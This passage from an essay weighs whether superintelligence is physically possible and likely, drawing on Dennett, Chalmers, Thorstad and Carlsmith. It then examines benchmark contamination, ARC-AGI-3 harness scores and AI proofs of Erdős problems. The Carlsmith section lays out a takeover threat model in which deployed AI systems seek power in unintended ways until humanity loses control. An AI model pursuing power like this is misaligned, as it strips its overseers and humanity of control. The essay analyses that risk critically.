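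On the other hand, New Savanna (2026) quotes a news report in which a Mr Nixon says that AI will, practically speaking, "achieve the outcomes that many religions claim their deities would be able to achieve". This prediction is grand but not supernatural. The Gospels count restoring sight to the blind as a miracle, and surgeons now do it routinely by removing cataracts. Kammerer's godlike being would likewise have to arise within the laws of physics. Readers can find his argument far-fetched, as he half expects them to, without thinking that it relies on faith.

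The comparison with religion is more useful for deciding whom to trust. People who hope to live forever as uploaded minds have a reason to want the case for superintelligence to succeed, and people who believe that God gave humans a unique place in creation may have a reason to want it to fail. Neither group's confidence should count for much on its own. It also matters which belief a critic is calling religious. Aleteia's examples are immortality and resurrection, but a person can think that the laws of nature permit superintelligence without expecting either.

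## From possible in principle to likely in fact

One can also consistently think that the laws of nature permit superintelligence and that nobody will ever build it. Dennett took roughly this view of conscious AI. In Dennett and Chalmers's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), a transcript of their discussion, Dennett said that people are "robots made of robots made of robots", so in principle someone could make a conscious agent out of other materials. He thought this required "absolutely no secret ingredients", but said "we're not going to see it".

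### Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic

Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic. Such a bridge is possible, but he didn't expect anyone to build one in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be a foolish thing to want. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, he said, and the ones we made would be "not so wonderful". He wanted engineers to build smart tools, not "artificial colleagues".

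The comparison to a bridge is weaker for superintelligence than for consciousness. Customers may have no use for a machine that feels things, but they would pay a lot for one that designed better drugs than any chemist. Development could also be funded in stages. A half-built bridge is worthless, so somebody would have to commit to the whole cost at the start, whereas a company can sell each improvement in AI and spend the money on the next. Superintelligence could therefore arrive without anyone having decided it was worth the total price.

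Chalmers gave a similar reply about incentives. Dennett's model of a good tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to you. Chalmers pointed out that Tesla had already added a button that made the car drive the route itself on motorways. He expected armies and financial firms to remove people from decisions as well, because they would be too slow. Dennett answered that if market pressures made autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

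Dennett also thought the task was enormously difficult. He guessed that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, was less than one per cent of an intelligent conscious AI, and said nobody knew how to supply the rest. His judgement of Watson was reasonable, but the AI systems of 2026 are very different, so this part of his case needs new evidence.

### What "absent defeaters" means

Chalmers's 2010 argument was already compatible with Dennett's prediction. He concluded that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

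Chalmers defines "defeater" more narrowly than the word suggests. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not count as one, so if there is such a ceiling, his argument is wrong. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, his conclusion that there will be superintelligence unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might not want to build more intelligent machines, governments might stop them, or the first machines to surpass us might conclude that creating successors is against their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. He asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the government would try to prevent such machines. They thought it wouldn't, because a foreign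 power would then probably build them first.

Dennett was predicting a motivational defeater, so he and Chalmers could both be right. Someone who accepts all of Chalmers's premises still doesn't know how likely superintelligence is, because the premises don't include the probability of a war or a ban that would prevent it. In 2010, Chalmers himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

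### Thorstad's case against fast self-improvement

Most predictions of superintelligence rely on machines that improve themselves. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these predictions assume far more growth than the evidence supports. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

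He examines a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty.

Suppose the machine does its own design work, so that design effort is proportional to its intelligence. How its intelligence then grows depends on whether improvement gets easier or harder. In the table below, we pretend that intelligence comes in units, and it doubles in the first year in every case.

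| As intelligence rises, further improvement gets | Growth | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, in inverse proportion | Hyperbolic | Infinite by the end of the second year |
| Neither easier nor harder | Exponential | 1,024 times the start |
| Harder, in proportion | Linear | 11 times the start |
| Harder, in proportion to the square | Slower and slower | About 5.6 times the start |

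Bostrom's argument for an explosion assumes the first row. He supports this assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, which he attributes to roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for a given improvement in chips rose about eighteenfold. More hardware also doesn't mean proportionately more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

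He thinks this is how research usually goes. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, because earlier researchers had found the easier ones. Bottlenecks slow progress further. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations are likely to be such bottlenecks.

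Chalmers defended a more optimistic view of growth by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

That is a good objection, but some of Thorstad's evidence supports it less clearly than it seems to. Chip capacity kept doubling for decades, even though each doubling was harder than the last, because the industry kept adding people and money. Copying an AI researcher might be a cheap way to add more researchers. Thorstad answers that easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether research effort or difficulty would grow faster.

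He also notes that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But the rating scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. Linear gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it's unclear why we should call that slow.

Thorstad says that his reasons don't make the explosion physically impossible. They also count much less against slow growth. In the third row of the table, intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level after 99 years. That is too slow for an explosion within months, but it is within the centuries Chalmers allowed.

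### What the possibility adds to arguments about risk

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depends heavily on speed. In it, a machine becomes superintelligent so quickly that one project gains a decisive advantage, and the machine then pursues goals that conflict with ours. Thorstad points out that slower growth would give rivals time to compete and governments time to react. If the danger is also more distant, people have less reason to work on it now, since safety methods for today's systems may not suit later ones.

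Carlsmith gives an argument that relies on neither an explosion nor superintelligence. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would do for them. The argument has six premises, all about the period before 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build such systems.
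2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of those in use will seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. This will grow until humanity permanently loses control.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

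The first premise claims much more than possibility in principle, since it requires the systems to be financially feasible by 2070. In 2021 Carlsmith gave it a probability of about 65%, and gave all six premises together about 5%. This implies a joint probability of about 8% for the other five if the first is true (0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.077), so becoming certain of the first premise, with nothing else changed, would have raised his overall estimate only from 5% to about 8%. In 2022 he raised that overall estimate to more than 10%.

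A proof that superintelligence is impossible wouldn't refute Carlsmith's argument either, because a machine can be better than us at hacking and persuasion without being far better at virtually everything. Dennett worried mainly about even less capable systems. He feared that people would lose important skills, just as many have stopped reading maps, and would hand major decisions to programs that were only smart tools.

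If superintelligence is physically possible, nobody can dismiss arguments about it by saying that the laws of nature will protect us. But anyone who wants to show that the danger is large must also argue for premises about engineering, incentives and goals.

### What successes and failures can prove

A single superintelligence would prove that superintelligence is possible, but no number of failed attempts to build one would prove it impossible, since people can fail for lack of money, time or good ideas.

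Failure to build superintelligence can still be evidence that it is impossible. Suppose you are 90% confident that superintelligence is physically possible, and you think that if it is, there's a 50% chance that someone will build it by 2100. If nobody has built it by then, your confidence should fall to about 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55). The drop is small because you thought failure by 2100 was as likely as not even if superintelligence is possible. The same failure would count much more heavily against someone who had been sure of success by 2040.

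Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible needs a law or a theorem that rules it out, and the arguments from Gödel and from complexity are attempts to provide one. Calling perpetual motion machines impossible required a law too. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for them. Centuries of failure made this a sensible policy, but the reason for calling such machines impossible came decades later, when physicists established the conservation of energy.

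Partial successes fall between these cases. A machine that does one difficult thing isn't a superintelligence, but it disproves the claim that no machine could ever do that thing. This assumes that the machine really did it, which AI companies' test scores don't always show.

### Landgrebe and Smith on benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their systems, are badly compromised. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which a system must fix real faults in published software. The leading systems scored nearly 80% on one version, SWE-bench Verified, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found contamination, meaning that the test or its answers were in the training data. Models from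 several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Contamination inflates the scores, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the true figure is much lower.

Landgrebe and Smith think a comparison with SWE-bench Pro does suggest this. Its designers tried to limit contamination, partly by using private software, and leading models scored only about 23% when it appeared in September 2025. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination doesn't explain the whole gap. Nor was 23% the limit of what models could do, clearly, since by December OpenAI was reporting 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on the public part of the test, though this was the company's own result and public problems can leak too.

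Landgrebe and Smith describe other kinds of contamination. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could guess it, which would be hard to do without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies found that no existing method detects contamination reliably in every setting.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust rankings based on votes. In Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people compare anonymous answers from two models and choose the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, also notes that they reflect users' preferences. In the last full week of November 2026, it listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon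 first overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 eighth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Because the two rankings place these models in opposite orders, at most one of them can be correct as a ranking of general ability.

Landgrebe and Smith admit that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A bad test shows only that one way of measuring ability has failed, so they say it would be a mistake to treat the audits as a vindication. The better question is what machines can do on tests whose answers they couldn't have learned beforehand.

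### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ordinary people can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps some of them unpublished.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

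The difference misled many people. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled with two settings enabled, one to keep reasoning and one to condense conversations.

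The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the higher score is relevant to what machines can do at all. The people who took the test didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move. Still, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to need fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain Astra's success on unpublished games. OpenAI could have trained Astra on the published games, which would teach it the general style, but a person who practised on them would learn from them too.

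The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. They are even weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the comparison is with about 500 members of the public, not the best human players. Newer results can't add much because scores were already near the maximum. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter by December, only 0.1 percentage points more than the earlier score.

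### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a machine can go beyond people, since every person who has tried one has failed. They also have no published answers to memorise, if they are really unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he hadn't known about.

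OpenAI's later claims are much better supported. On 1 August 2026 it announced ten new results by Astra, including solutions to three of Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of these problems, told the magazine that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". The results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, nobody has to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, according to SiliconANGLE. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed.

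OpenAI had not said how many other problems Astra had tried and failed to solve. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called this the missing number and asked for a list of problems fixed in advance, so that every failure would count. A month later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provided such a list. It contains 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 open problems on his site because they seemed especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

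Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

In extra attempts with larger budgets and other settings, Astra solved three more. It solved the first two in all ten attempts across the official run and the extra ones. It made between two and five attempts at most of the remaining problems and never succeeded. All of this cost more than $220,000, most of which went on failed attempts.

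For comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems with known answers. Unsolved problems are harder, and Lean adds a lot of work, so the drop from 98% to 3% need not be a sign of contamination. When an earlier OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, because it also had to prove a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite.

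A score of 3% is also better than it looks, since no human had solved any of the 68 problems before August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of them by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Those proofs came from OpenAI's own work and don't change Astra's official score, which is still the clearest success rate under fixed conditions.

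Contamination can't easily explain Astra's solutions. The tested models had no internet access, and their training data ended no later than June 2026, before any of the problems had a known solution. Everyone could conceivably have overlooked an old solution, as the 2025 episode shows. But Bloom had chosen these problems with some care, and Astra had to produce a complete proof that a computer accepted, while GPT-5 had only needed to find a reference.

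Landgrebe and Smith could accept these results and reply that mathematics is not the kind of open-ended, changing environment they mean. That reply would protect their thesis about human intelligence, but the results would still count against the broader suspicion that machines do well only when the answers have leaked into their training data.

### Research without a checkable answer

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment tests it and whether the conclusion follows. This makes such work much harder to turn into a benchmark. ARC Prize says it is still exploring how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation.

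Suppose a team of scientists gave an AI system the question behind their own unpublished project, and the system ran the experiments and wrote a paper. Because their findings were unpublished, the system couldn't have produced a good paper by copying them. But the scientists would have to judge the paper themselves, and they might have firm ideas about how to answer the question. If they rejected it, that would be some evidence that this system couldn't yet do research of that kind, but little evidence that no later system could.
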